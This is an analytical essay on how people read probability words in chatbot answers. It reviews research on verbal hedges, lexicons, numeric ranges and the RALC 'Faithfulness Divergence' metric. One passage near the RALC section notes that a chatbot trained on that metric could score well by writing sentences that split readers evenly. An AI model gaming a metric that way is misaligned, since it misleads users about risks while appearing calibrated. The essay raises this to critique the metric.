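Kejriwal (2026), a co-author of the study, describes the result in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* as a gap between what chatbots mean and what people hear. In his example, a model uses "likely" for an 80% probability while a reader assumes about 65%. But the models in the experiment were reading phrases, not writing them, and a model that reads "likely" as 80% won't necessarily be right 80% of the time when it writes the word.

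### What a word is worth when a model writes it

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, measured this second quantity with a method called VOCAL. They had models answer exam-style questions and include expressions of uncertainty, then recorded which answers were right. VOCAL gives each expression a value *c* between 0 and 1, and adjusts the values to minimise the average of

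−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 100 answers contain only "I think" and 70 of them are right, the best value for "I think" is 0.70. When an answer contains several expressions, VOCAL averages their values. It also pulls the values of similar expressions together, because a rare phrase such as "faint chance" may occur in too few answers to give a stable result.

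On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's "very likely" scored 0.355, compared with 0.853 in a table of human readings that the researchers had compiled from earlier studies. "Likely" scored 0, compared with 0.655. The 0 probably means only that "likely" ranked last, not that GPT-4o was wrong whenever it used the word. All 11 values listed for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, and they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that someone stretched a narrower range of scores to fill the scale. The order is still striking, because "I think" ranked well above "very likely", while people rank "very likely" higher.

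The human table did especially badly on a set of school mathematics problems. Its values gave a randomly chosen right answer from GPT-4o more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 41% of the time. This is worse than chance, so taking GPT-4o's hedges at face value would have been slightly misleading. VOCAL's values raised the figure to about 60%.

VOCAL's values may not carry over to other subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by repeating the question and counting how many of the new answers didn't contradict the sentence. They averaged this confidence for each expression. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 11 points on new questions from the same set and by 26 on questions from other sets. All 13 models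 did worse when the subject changed. This is only indirect evidence about VOCAL, because Liu and Cohan measured consistency and VOCAL uses correctness, but it suggests that how often a chatbot is right when it says "probably" may differ between subjects such as geography and medicine.

VOCAL's values can't replace human readings, because no readers are involved in calculating them. A developer can use the values to detect that people trust a phrase too much, but only if the developer already knows how people read it.

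### Ten answers are not ten readers

Asking a model ten times what "likely" means in the ibuprofen reply is most like asking Ruth ten times. Asking Ruth repeatedly would measure how much one reader's answers vary, which for probability words is much less than answers differ between people. The variation in the model's answers may therefore not show how much readers differ.

Even as a measure of one reader, the spread of a model's answers depends on the temperature setting. GPT-4o's interquartile range was 4 points at one temperature and 39 at another, while GPT-4's stayed at about 1 point at both. Part of GPT-4o's increase may be an artefact, because the researchers recorded any probability that the model gave to something other than a number as −1. One could adjust the temperature until a model's spread matched a human panel's, but that would require the panel's results first, and a setting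 that worked for "likely" might be quite wrong for "possible". The choice of pronoun, which has little to do with readers, also affected the spread. Ballon reports that when the USC researchers replaced "they" with "he" or "she" in their scenarios, the models' answers varied less, and for several phrases the models gave nearly the same number every time.

Asking several different models seems more like assembling a panel, because each may have its own reading, but the models may still differ much less than people do. Kejriwal suggests that models may average over the conflicting ways people use a word in the texts they learn from. If he is right, each model's reading reflects an average of many people's usage, and these averages vary much less than the usage of individual people.

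Asking models for a reason reduced the variation within most models but increased the variation between them. A researcher using models in place of readers could therefore conclude that asking for a reason made readers agree more or less, depending on which variation they measured. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pools the two kinds by fitting one distribution to three ratings from each of several models, but this still doesn't measure how people differ.

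### Texts that divide both models and people

Disagreement among models may still be a useful clue to where people will disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, for example as negative campaigning or not. The three researchers, all PhD students, independently classified the same texts using the same written instructions.

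Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), measures disagreement among the models, where *p* is the share of models that answered yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three coders agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that the coders disagreed on.

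The researchers also recruited 165 members of the public, about 11 for each task, and gave them the ten texts from each study that the models had agreed on most and the ten they had agreed on least. These people disagreed more about the texts that had divided the models, by 0.14 on the same measure. This is better evidence for our purposes because the models' disagreement came first and predicted disagreement in a new group of people. Comparing the two extremes probably makes the prediction look stronger than it would be for ordinary texts.

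A Gini value of 0.25 is roughly what results when 11 models give one answer and two give another. A two-to-one split among three people gives 0.44. The models thus seem to have been less divided than the people, even on texts that divided both groups. Part of this difference is due to selection, since texts picked because three people split will include some that a larger group would mostly agree on. Still, a large Gini value among models is better evidence that people will disagree about a text than of how much they will disagree.

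Nakamura and colleagues attribute the shared disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and the instructions. When they rewrote one study's instructions to be clearer, agreement among the human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models agreed better with people too. (Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.)

It's less clear that the finding extends to probability words, because much of the disagreement about them has a different cause. Ruth may always read "likely" as 60% and Owen may always read it as 90%. The word is clear to both of them, but they use it differently, and a set of models could all answer 75% without revealing that difference. GPT-4's range in Belem's experiment was only 1 point, against the panel's 15, which suggests that such differences can easily disappear. "Possible" is more promising,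 because it is notorious for dividing people and also produced the most disagreement among the 19 models. But "possible" has two recognisable meanings, so it resembles an ambiguous text more than "likely" does.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving a few hundred hedged AI answers to both a human panel and a set of models, and checking whether the answers the models interpret most differently are also the ones people interpret most differently. Until then, a developer could reasonably use models to pick out the replies most likely to divide readers, and then pay people to read those. The developer would also need to include some randomly chosen replies, as in the procedure Nakamura and colleagues recommend for classifying texts, to find sentences that all the models read the same way but people read differently.

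## Wording that brings readers closer together

A developer who knows that a reply divides its readers can reword it. Researchers have tried putting numbers beside the words, fixing what each word means, and converting one person's words into another's. A remedy can reduce reading bias without reducing reader spread, or the reverse. Suppose the ibuprofen chatbot means a 75% chance of relief. If a new wording moves Ruth, Daniel and Owen from 60, 75 and 90% to 70, 75 and 80%, the spread falls from 30 points to 10 while the bias stays at zero. If it moves three other readers from 50, 65 and 80% to 60, 75 and 90%, the bias disappears but the spread stays at 30 points. Most experiments only count how often readings match an official range, which mixes the two effects.

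### Numbers in climate reports

In a 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers the same climate sentences in four formats. One group saw only the words. A second could press a button to open the climate panel's official table, in which "very likely" means above 90%. A third saw the official range beside each term in the sentence. The fourth saw narrower ranges within those, 5 points wide for "very likely" and "very unlikely" and 10 points wide for the other terms.

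Among people who saw no numbers in the text, 53% of best estimates were outside the official range, compared with 41% among people who did see them. The table below gives the median best estimate for each term and the median gap between a person's lowest and highest estimates.

| Term | Official range | Best estimate, no numbers in text | Best estimate, numbers in text | Personal range, no numbers | Personal range, numbers |
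|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% | 26 points | 16 points |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% | 30 points | 23 points |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% | 29 points | 21 points |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% | 23 points | 16 points |

Reading bias clearly fell, most for "very unlikely", although the median for that term was still well above the official limit. Each term also became less vague to individual readers.

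The fall from 53 to 41% in estimates outside the official range doesn't show whether readers moved closer together, because estimates can miss the range when most people lean the same way or when their readings are scattered. The comparison between the two groups given numbers is more useful. For three of the four terms, best estimates varied less from person to person in the group given narrow ranges, and the average reduction was 7%. Personal ranges shrank more, from 23 points to 11 for "very likely" and from 32 to 19 for "likely". The narrower numbers brought readers somewhat closer together but didn't make them noticeably more accurate, since both groups' best estimates fell within the official ranges about equally often.

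The official table helped much less. With the table, 13.5% of personal ranges for the four terms were entirely inside the official ones, compared with 6.1% without it. People still put some terms in the wrong order, such as giving "likely" a higher number than "very likely". The comparison between formats was not fully random, because the researchers assigned the first 79 volunteers only to the two groups without numbers in the text.

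The main result held up well when *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) repeated the comparison with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. One group could consult the official table, and the other saw the numbers in every sentence. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses. Numbers in the text raised the share of best estimates inside the official range from 19 to 37% for "very likely" and from 16 to 32% for "very unlikely". The gains for "likely" and "unlikely" were at most 10 percentage points. The numbers also made the terms' meanings more similar across languages, which matters for a chatbot that answers in many of them.

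Even so, about 60% of estimates fell outside the official range when the sentence included it. The climate panel's notation may be part of the reason. "Likely" officially means anything above 66%, including 95%, but a reader who knows that "very likely" starts at 90% could reasonably assume that "likely" stops there. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readings were less biased towards the middle when the text gave both ends of the range ("66–100%") than when it gave only the lower end ("> 66%").

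### Brackets, tables and pop-ups

Wintle and colleagues tested a scale without this problem. US intelligence agencies define "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%, and none of their ranges overlap. Each of the 924 participants read eight statements from intelligence reports. One group saw only the words, and another could click a link to the official table. A third saw the range in a pop-up when they moved the mouse over the term. The fourth saw it in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

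| What readers saw | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up helped little, partly because only about half the people who had them used them. Those who opened the table did so for two of the eight statements on average. Among people who used the aids at least once, the overlap rose to 44% with the table and 49% with the pop-up. These people may already have been more careful readers, but their overlap was still much lower than that of the group with brackets, who saw the numbers without having to do anything. If a chatbot company defined its probability words on a help page, even fewer people would probably look, since nobody would be telling them that the definitions were there.

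Brackets also made readers' best estimates substantially less scattered than those of the other groups, especially for "very unlikely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues show this in a plot but don't give a standard deviation for each group, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

### Scoring the overlap

To calculate the overlap, Wintle and colleagues divided the part that two ranges share by the whole stretch that they cover together:

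overlap = (lower of the two upper limits − higher of the two lower limits) ÷ (higher of the two upper limits − lower of the two lower limits)

Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, while the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap score is 10/19, or 52.6%. If the reader had answered 30–40%, the ranges would not have touched, and the score would have been (20 − 30) / (40 − 5), or about −29%. A negative score measures how far apart the ranges are.

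Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this formula penalises people for being precise. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% has understood the official range of 55–80%, but scores only 15/25, or 60%. Mandel and Irwin instead calculated the share of the reader's range that lies inside the official one. This reader then scores 100%, and the reader who answered 1–15% for "very unlikely" scores 10/14, or 71%.

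They rescored the same experiment and got 82% with brackets, 60% with the table or the pop-up, and 51% with words alone. They also discarded 190 answers in which the lowest value was above the highest, whereas Wintle and colleagues had put the values in order. Every score rose, but brackets still scored well above the other formats.

Neither score measures how far readers differ from one another. If Ruth takes "likely" to mean 55–60% and Owen takes it to mean 75–80%, both score 20% on the first formula and 100% on the second, even though no probability fits both readings. A bracketed range of 55–80% is unlikely to reduce such differences much, because both readings fall within it. To shrink the spread below 25 points, a writer would have to use a narrower range.

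### A range for the word or for the event

Mandel and Irwin were more worried that readers might well mistake the bracketed numbers for the analyst's estimate of a particular event. In "It is likely [55–80%] that they will attack", the numbers define "likely" in general. The analyst might think the chance of this attack is 75–85%, which straddles the official ranges for "likely" and "very likely", and choose the weaker word out of caution. The brackets would then lead readers to agree on a range that differs from the analyst's own estimate.

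Ruth would almost certainly make this mistake if the chatbot wrote that ibuprofen "will likely (55–80%) ease the pain", because nothing in the sentence indicates that the numbers come from a dictionary. Budescu suggests treating the official range as a default and narrowing it when the evidence allows. If "likely" normally means 60–85%, a writer with better information could write "likely (65–75%)". The range then describes the event, as readers already assume.

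A chatbot needs a good enough estimate to justify giving a numerical range. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that this is hard, since the average confidence behind GPT-5's expressions was off by 26 points when the subject changed. A developer could easily make a chatbot print "65–75%" after every "likely", and readers would probably agree more, but the narrow range would imply knowledge that the model may not have.

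### Lexicons built from readers' usage

Committees usually write official lexicons, and the results can differ widely. When Ho and colleagues compared the US and British intelligence lexicons in 2015, the two defined every phrase differently. "Unlikely" meant 20–45% in the US lexicon and 15–20% in the British one, so the ranges overlapped only at 20%.

Ho and colleagues built lexicons from what readers already thought the words meant, using the numbers that more than 300 Americans in the international climate survey gave each phrase on its own. Their first method plots everyone's best estimates for each phrase and puts the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where their curves cross. Their second method averages people's membership functions and puts the boundary where one phrase begins to fit better than the next.

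| Phrase | Climate panel | From best estimates | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

They then checked how often British and Australian readers' best estimates fell inside each set of ranges. The panel's ranges contained 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones. The ranges based on membership functions contained 50% and 45%, and those based on best estimates contained slightly fewer.

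Ho and colleagues took the answers these readers had given with the panel's own table available and scored them against different ranges. The new lexicon therefore reduces reading bias by moving the intended meaning towards the readers, but leaves reader spread unchanged. Some of the improvement also comes from wider ranges, since the range for "very likely" grew from 10 points to 25 or 35. Wider ranges match more answers but make the words less informative. If every word were defined as 0–100%, every answer would match, but the words would convey no information about probability.

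With only four phrases to cover the whole scale, the new ranges also make "likely" include chances of 40 and 45%, which few people would call likely in conversation. Ho and colleagues used a fuller set of phrases in their second study. They built a lexicon from the ratings of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. The membership-function version matched 79% of the British judgements, compared with 53% for the US lexicon and 56% for the British analysts' own. The version based on best estimates matched only 58%, so the gain depended heavily on how the lexicon was built.

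A chatbot developer could start from a much larger dataset, Kucharski's quiz, in which five thousand people each gave a single number for each of 19 phrases. Having only one number per person for each phrase limits the developer to the first of the two methods, but the data also show which phrases to leave out. "Realistic possibility" produced the most scattered answers, yet it was one of the six categories in the British lexicon. Replacing such phrases with ones that people already agree about should bring readers closer together, whether or not they see the definitions.

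The developer would also have to make the chatbot follow the lexicon, which means working out a probability before choosing a word. One lexicon might not be enough. Ho and colleagues point out that people may interpret "unlikely" differently for an ordinary painkiller and for an experimental treatment of a fatal disease, and recommend a separate lexicon for each application. An intelligence agency can do that, but a chatbot may discuss both drugs in one conversation. Small risks are also a problem, because the lowest category in the US intelligence scale is "almost no chance", at 1–5%, which leaves no word for a one-in-a-thousand chance of stomach bleeding.

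### Converting one person's phrases into another's

With a lexicon, everyone has to accept the same meanings. Tzur Karelitz and David Budescu instead explored letting people keep their own vocabularies and converting between them. When a forecaster says "probable", software replaces it with the phrase the recipient would use for the same chance.

The software needs a way to match phrases. It could pick the pair whose membership functions overlap most between the two people, or rank each person's phrases from lowest to highest and match the ranks. The experiment with Maryland students described earlier suggests that matching ranks would work fairly well, since phrases with the same rank were the most alike in use. Early work from Karelitz and Budescu's project, published in 2002, tested several conversion methods in two studies and found that two relatively simple ones improved communication.

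The researchers planned a larger project, a "Linguistic Probability Translator" for experts and the people they advise, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants. It would convert phrases into numbers, numbers into phrases, or one phrase into another. It could also combine several experts' forecasts into the single expression that best suited the decision maker. The translations were meant to preserve a phrase's effect as well as its number, so a phrase that encouraged its original audience should also encourage the next one.

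In our example, a chatbot that meant 75% would write "likely" for Daniel. Ruth reads "likely" as 60%, so the chatbot might write "very likely" for her, and it would need something weaker than "likely" for Owen. If the conversions were perfect, all three would end up at 75%. The reader spread for "likely" would not change, because reader spread measures how differently people read the same text. A study of conversion therefore has to compare people's readings of the same intended probability, even when the wording differs.

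Conversion could reduce differences between readers more than any lexicon, but it takes a lot of work from them. The Maryland students set 77 sliders to describe seven phrases, which few people would do before asking a chatbot about back pain. A chatbot might instead estimate a user's vocabulary from a few questions, but less precisely. A converted reply also might not work for other readers. If Ruth forwarded hers to Owen, he would read "very likely" in his own way and end up further from 75% than if the reply had not been converted.

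A chatbot that knows the chance is 75% could simply write "75%", even if it knows Ruth well enough to pick the right phrase for her.

### Words or numbers

Many organisations still resist that option, partly because "a 70% chance" sounds like the result of a calculation when it may be no more than someone's judgement. Words can also accommodate disagreement. Budescu and colleagues note that the climate panel chose them partly because its authors might put quite different numbers on the same event, and a phrase such as "likely" allows them all to agree on the same sentence.

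Some readers also prefer words. In the student survey described earlier, 70% preferred to receive numbers, but a large minority did not. Words can also convey encouragement or warning, which Teigen calls directionality.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that numbers can be ambiguous too. "70%" could mean exactly, about, at least or at most 70%. People also respond differently to the same number in different settings. In the malaria experiment described earlier, a 30% chance seemed higher for a trip to Calcutta than for one to Honolulu.

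Writers usually answer the charge of false precision by giving a range. From "60 to 80%", readers learn roughly where the chance lies and how unsure the writer is, whereas with "likely" they have to guess both. Avoiding numbers doesn't prevent false precision, because readers supply their own. When Owen reads "likely", he already has 90% in mind.

Ranges also create some disagreement. Experiments by Nathan Dieckmann and others found that people differ on where in a range the truth probably lies, and tend to favour the part that suits their views. Adding a best estimate, as in "60 to 80%, most likely 70%", reduces these differences.

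The malaria result is a weaker objection than it seems. Everyone in that experiment had read "30%", so they agreed about what the text said but felt differently about it. That difference can still affect what people do, but replacing "30%" with "unlikely" wouldn't remove it and would add disagreement about the probability.

Resistance to numbers can also fade. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Some were reluctant at first because they thought numbers would make their judgements look like scientific measurements, but they got used to it. The numbers also made people pay more attention to the judgements. Readers sometimes ask for numbers. In *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, several participants who tried the climate panel's verbal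 scale saw value in it but suggested printing the probabilities beside the phrases.

Words may not help once a forecast includes numbers. In a further experiment by Mandel and Irwin, 1,202 people read an intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the chance in words, in words with a numerical range, or as a range alone. They report that people's readings matched the official meaning better in both formats with numbers than with words alone. Removing the words did no measurable harm. In the group with words alone, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, although everyone had seen a list of the official terms shortly beforehand. About one person in nine in that group gave 50% as the lowest, best and highest value, which suggests that they couldn't connect the word with a number.

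In medicine, adding words to the numbers may do harm. In 2016, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf told people about the risks of a cancer treatment, either with a number alone, such as "up to 1 in 10", or with a term such as "common" before the number. People overestimated the risks in both formats, but with the term they overestimated much more and their answers varied more. The two experiments probably had different results because "likely" fits 60–90% naturally, while "common" suggests something far more frequent than one case in ten. The chatbot's "small risk of stomach bleeding" would probably be clearer as "about 1 in 1,000 people", if that is the right figure, with no adjective.

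These experiments don't settle how to help readers who dislike numbers or struggle with them. A lexicon doesn't solve the problem either, because Wintle and colleagues found that less numerate readers tended to agree less with the official ranges. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) gave separate advice for three levels of audience in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. They found the evidence limited and called for research into how to express subjective probabilities so that laypeople understand them. Unlike a printed report, a chatbot can put the number first for one reader and explain it in a sentence or a picture for another.

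### Changes that need no number

A chatbot often has no probability worth stating. Software such as RALC can rewrite the chatbot's hedges automatically, but it needs an estimate of confidence. Two other changes to the wording can be made without that estimate.

One way to bring readers closer together is to say exactly what the event is, as Budescu and colleagues recommend. In their experiment, participants gave "likely" significantly higher numbers in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. The sentences also differed in other ways, so vagueness may not fully explain the gap. The ibuprofen reply would leave less to interpretation if "ease the pain" became "cut the pain by at least half within two hours", provided the evidence is about that outcome.

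The other is to use a positive term instead of a negative one where possible. In Wintle's experiment, the standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Nobody compared the two wordings for the same event, so a writer can't count on the whole 8-point difference, but "the pain will likely ease" is probably a safer choice than "the pain is unlikely to persist". This works less well for harms. "You will very likely avoid stomach bleeding" might produce closer agreement on the number than "bleeding is very unlikely", but it sounds like reassurance, and someone with a history of ulcers needs to notice the risk.

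## Whether reader disagreement should count as a reliability metric

Suppose a weather chatbot writes "rain is possible" only when the chance of rain is 35%, and it does rain on 35% of those days. The chatbot is perfectly calibrated, but the four readers on the invented panel still take "possible" to mean 10, 30, 50 and 50%. If each of them would move a picnic indoors when the chance of rain is at least 40%, only two would move it.

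The case for counting reader disagreement as part of an AI system's reliability is that calibration tests don't measure it. These tests compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, but people usually see only a sentence. If readers draw different conclusions from that sentence, it has failed to convey a single message, even if the model is well calibrated.

Whether reader disagreement is a failure of reliability depends on what the system is for. The reliability coefficient described earlier shows how well ratings distinguish the items being rated, whereas engineers use "reliability" to mean that a system does its job dependably. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that any claim of reliability in the engineering sense needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (including the intended users) and evidence. In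 one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, although no single component seems to have failed. A developer could similarly define a chatbot's failure as leaving its intended users with the wrong idea of a risk, in which case misreadings that did so would count as reliability failures.

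Existing reliability measures tend to leave out how readers understand an answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for the consistency, robustness, predictability and safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks. Three of the metrics compare an agent's stated confidence with its results, but none measures what a person understands from the agent's words.

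### What disagreement costs readers

The cost of disagreement can be calculated exactly if we measure error by squaring it. Let *r* be one person's reading, written as a number from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. That person's squared error, also known as the Brier score, is (*r* − *y*)². Let *m* be the average reading. Each person's error then has two parts:

*r* − *y* = (*r* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*)

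Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part, plus twice their product. The second part is the same for everyone, and the first part averages to zero across the readers, so the product disappears when we take the average. This leaves:

average squared error = (*m* − *y*)² + average of (*r* − *m*)²

The first term is the squared error of the average reading, and the second is the variance of the readings.

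If the chatbot says rain is possible and the day stays dry, the four readers' squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.15. The average reading of 0.35 has a squared error of 0.1225, and the variance of the readings adds the other 0.0275. This variance divides by four, not three, because it describes only these four readers. If it rains, the average reading's squared error is 0.4225, and disagreement adds the same 0.0275, so the average squared error is 0.45.

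Disagreement helps some people on dry days, when Reader A, who said 10%, does very well. But over many days with a 35% chance of rain, the four readers' average error is 0.65 × 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.255, compared with 0.2275 if they had all read 35%. Their disagreement raises the error by about 12%, and making the chatbot better calibrated can't remove any of that increase, because it is already perfectly calibrated.

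Squared error is only one way to measure how bad a mistake is, and the picnickers care only about whether their reading is above or below 40%. Still, the calculation shows that disagreement adds error of its own, separate from any bias in the average reading.

### RALC and Faithfulness Divergence

In May 2026, Yeh and colleagues published Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC), a system that builds reader disagreement into a measure of AI confidence. RALC rewrites the hedges in an answer so that the answer sounds about as confident as it should.

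RALC represents how confident an answer sounds as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and the concentration is α + β. The concentration can be estimated from the mean *m* and variance *v* of a set of ratings:

concentration = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1

The panel variances calculated earlier give concentrations of about 5 for "possible", 18 for "unlikely" and 125 for "likely", the word on which the readers almost agreed.

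Yeh and colleagues score each answer by how much the truth would change this distribution. If the answer is right, they add 1 to α, and if it is wrong, they add 1 to β. They then measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, and multiply it by the concentration:

Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

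A lower score is better. The score uses multiplication because concentration can stand for the amount of evidence behind a belief, so overturning a firmly held belief should count as a bigger surprise.

The name "Faithfulness Divergence" can cause confusion because other researchers use "faithful" differently. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls an answer's hedging faithful if it matches the model's uncertainty, such as how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer when asked again. A confident mistake can be faithful in this sense, but it gets a very poor Faithfulness Divergence.

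To rewrite an answer, RALC starts with an estimate of the model's confidence. This can come from ratings of the answer's wording, from the probabilities the model gave to its words, or from asking the question 20 times and counting how many answers agree. RALC then adjusts the estimate's mean with a formula fitted to questions whose correct answers are known. It finds the five hedges in a lexicon with the closest distributions, and another language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

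Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open models and three sets of questions. The version that ran each question 20 times worked best. It reduced Faithfulness Divergence by 22% on exam questions and by 66% on each of the other two sets, and it cut calibration error by 45 to 59%. Confident wording was also a better sign of a right answer after rewriting. On the exam questions, the chance that a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one rose from 51% to 64%.

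The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions, so one can't be reliably inferred from the other. When RALC used word probabilities to rewrite GPT-OSS-20B's exam answers, the calibration error fell from 0.152 to 0.138, but Faithfulness Divergence more than doubled, from 0.579 to 1.333.

RALC adjusts the mean but not the concentration, then looks for hedges that match both. If an answer originally divided its raters, RALC looks for hedges that divide them about as much, rather than trying to make readers agree. In the version that worked best, the concentration comes from the model's repeated answers instead of from readers. α is the number of answers in the largest group of matching answers and β is the number of other answers, so the concentration (α + β) is always 20, the number of times the model answered the question.

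Three small language models, rather than people, rated each answer three times, with instructions to score sentences without hedges close to 100 and with examples of human ratings from Tao and colleagues' benchmark. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.85 with the human averages in that benchmark. This is reasonable evidence that the models can estimate an average reading, but very weak evidence about concentration, because Tao and colleagues had already filtered out most of the disagreement between people.

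Even the averages could be wrong for some hedges. If RALC's raters assign "possible" a higher probability than people do, as the models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* did, RALC would use the word for answers that should sound 50% likely, and people would take those answers to be less likely than that.

Human raters would be better, though a panel can also agree more than ordinary readers would. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) notes that in studies comparing models with paid participants, two people who follow the same guidelines may agree partly because of the guidelines. It instead compares models with people who highlighted web pages for their own purposes. Highlighting a passage is a different task from judging a hedge, but the concern also applies to Tao's workers, because their instructions included scores for sample sentences.

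### A lower penalty for more disagreement

Faithfulness Divergence rewards disagreement between readers rather than penalising it. For example, two answers might both sound 90% certain on average but differ in how much their readings vary. Readings of the first follow Beta(9, 1), with a concentration of 10 and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Readings of the second follow Beta(0.9, 0.1), with a concentration of 1 and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

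If the first answer is right, the KL divergence is ln(10/9) − 1/10, or about 0.0054, and multiplying by 10 gives 0.054. The same method gives the other values in the table, which also shows the readers' average squared error.

| | Faithfulness Divergence, answer right | Faithfulness Divergence, answer wrong | Squared error, answer right | Squared error, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1), readers mostly agree | 0.05 | 3.7 | 0.018 | 0.818 |
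| Beta(0.9, 0.1), readers disagree more | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.055 | 0.855 |

Whether the answer is right or wrong, greater reader disagreement lowers Faithfulness Divergence and raises the squared error by the difference between the two variances.

The gap is widest when a text splits its readers completely. Suppose half of them take an answer to be certainly true and half take it to be certainly false. A Beta distribution with a mean of 50% and a concentration of 0.01 approximates this, and its Faithfulness Divergence is about 0.007, which is nearly perfect. If every reader instead took the answer to be 50% likely to be true, the score would approach 0.5. The text that splits its readers therefore scores far better, even though it leaves half of them completely wrong and its squared error is twice as high, at about 0.50 compared with 0.25.

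Something similar happened in Yeh and colleagues' own test of the measure. They compared a group of wrong answers that sounded 66% certain on average but divided the raters with a group of right answers that sounded 45% certain and divided them less. Lower scores are better, and the wrong answers scored slightly better than the right ones, at 0.486 against 0.550. Their squared error was worse, at 0.557 against 0.348. Yeh and colleagues regard the measure's ordering as correct, because they define surprise so that a strongly held mistake counts for more.

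That definition makes sense for one person's belief. If Owen is only weakly inclined to think that ibuprofen will help, he shouldn't be very surprised when it doesn't. But in RALC, the concentration represents agreement between readers. If Owen reads an answer as 90% certain and it is wrong, he is just as surprised whether Ruth read it as 90% or 60%. Treating a divided audience as one hesitant person therefore makes the audience look better informed than it is.

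Yeh and colleagues describe Faithfulness Divergence as a diagnostic tool to use alongside calibration, not as a training objective. They add that it isn't a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that rewards people for stating their true beliefs. These warnings matter because a chatbot trained to minimise the measure could score well by writing sentences that split readers evenly, so it can't be used as a penalty for reader disagreement.

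### Agreement on the wrong reading

Readers can all agree and still be mistaken. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but inaccurate. If all four panel members took "possible" to mean 60% when the chance of rain was 35%, their spread would be zero, but the bias would add 0.25² = 0.0625 to their average squared error. That is more than twice the 0.0275 that their disagreement had added.

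There is good reason never to report reader spread without the error in the average reading. Disagreement still matters, since both add to the total error. Even when an AI answer has no intended meaning, researchers can partly assess the average reading. They can collect many forecasts that use "possible", average people's readings of them and compare the result with how often the events happened. This gives them a standard for the average reading even if nobody ever tied the word to a number.

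### Whether the spread belongs to the readers

Reader A gives low numbers for all three phrases, and a developer can't do much about that. Perhaps it's unfair to give a chatbot a lower score because its users read the same words differently.

People can also read numbers differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about designs for showing an AI's confidence, including labels such as "85%". Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked. Several switched between interpretations during a single interview, so some of what looks like disagreement between people may come from individuals changing their interpretation. Eight interviews are too few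 to show how common any of this is.

Other fields expect a product to work for its intended users, even though those users differ. Pan and colleagues include the intended users in the conditions under which a system has to work. A European guideline on medicine leaflets, available from Kosovo's medicines agency (AKPPM) as *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), suggests that interviewers reassure participants that they are not the ones being tested, the leaflet is. It also recommends including people who find written information difficult, and the company is expected to fix the leaflet if they misunderstand it.

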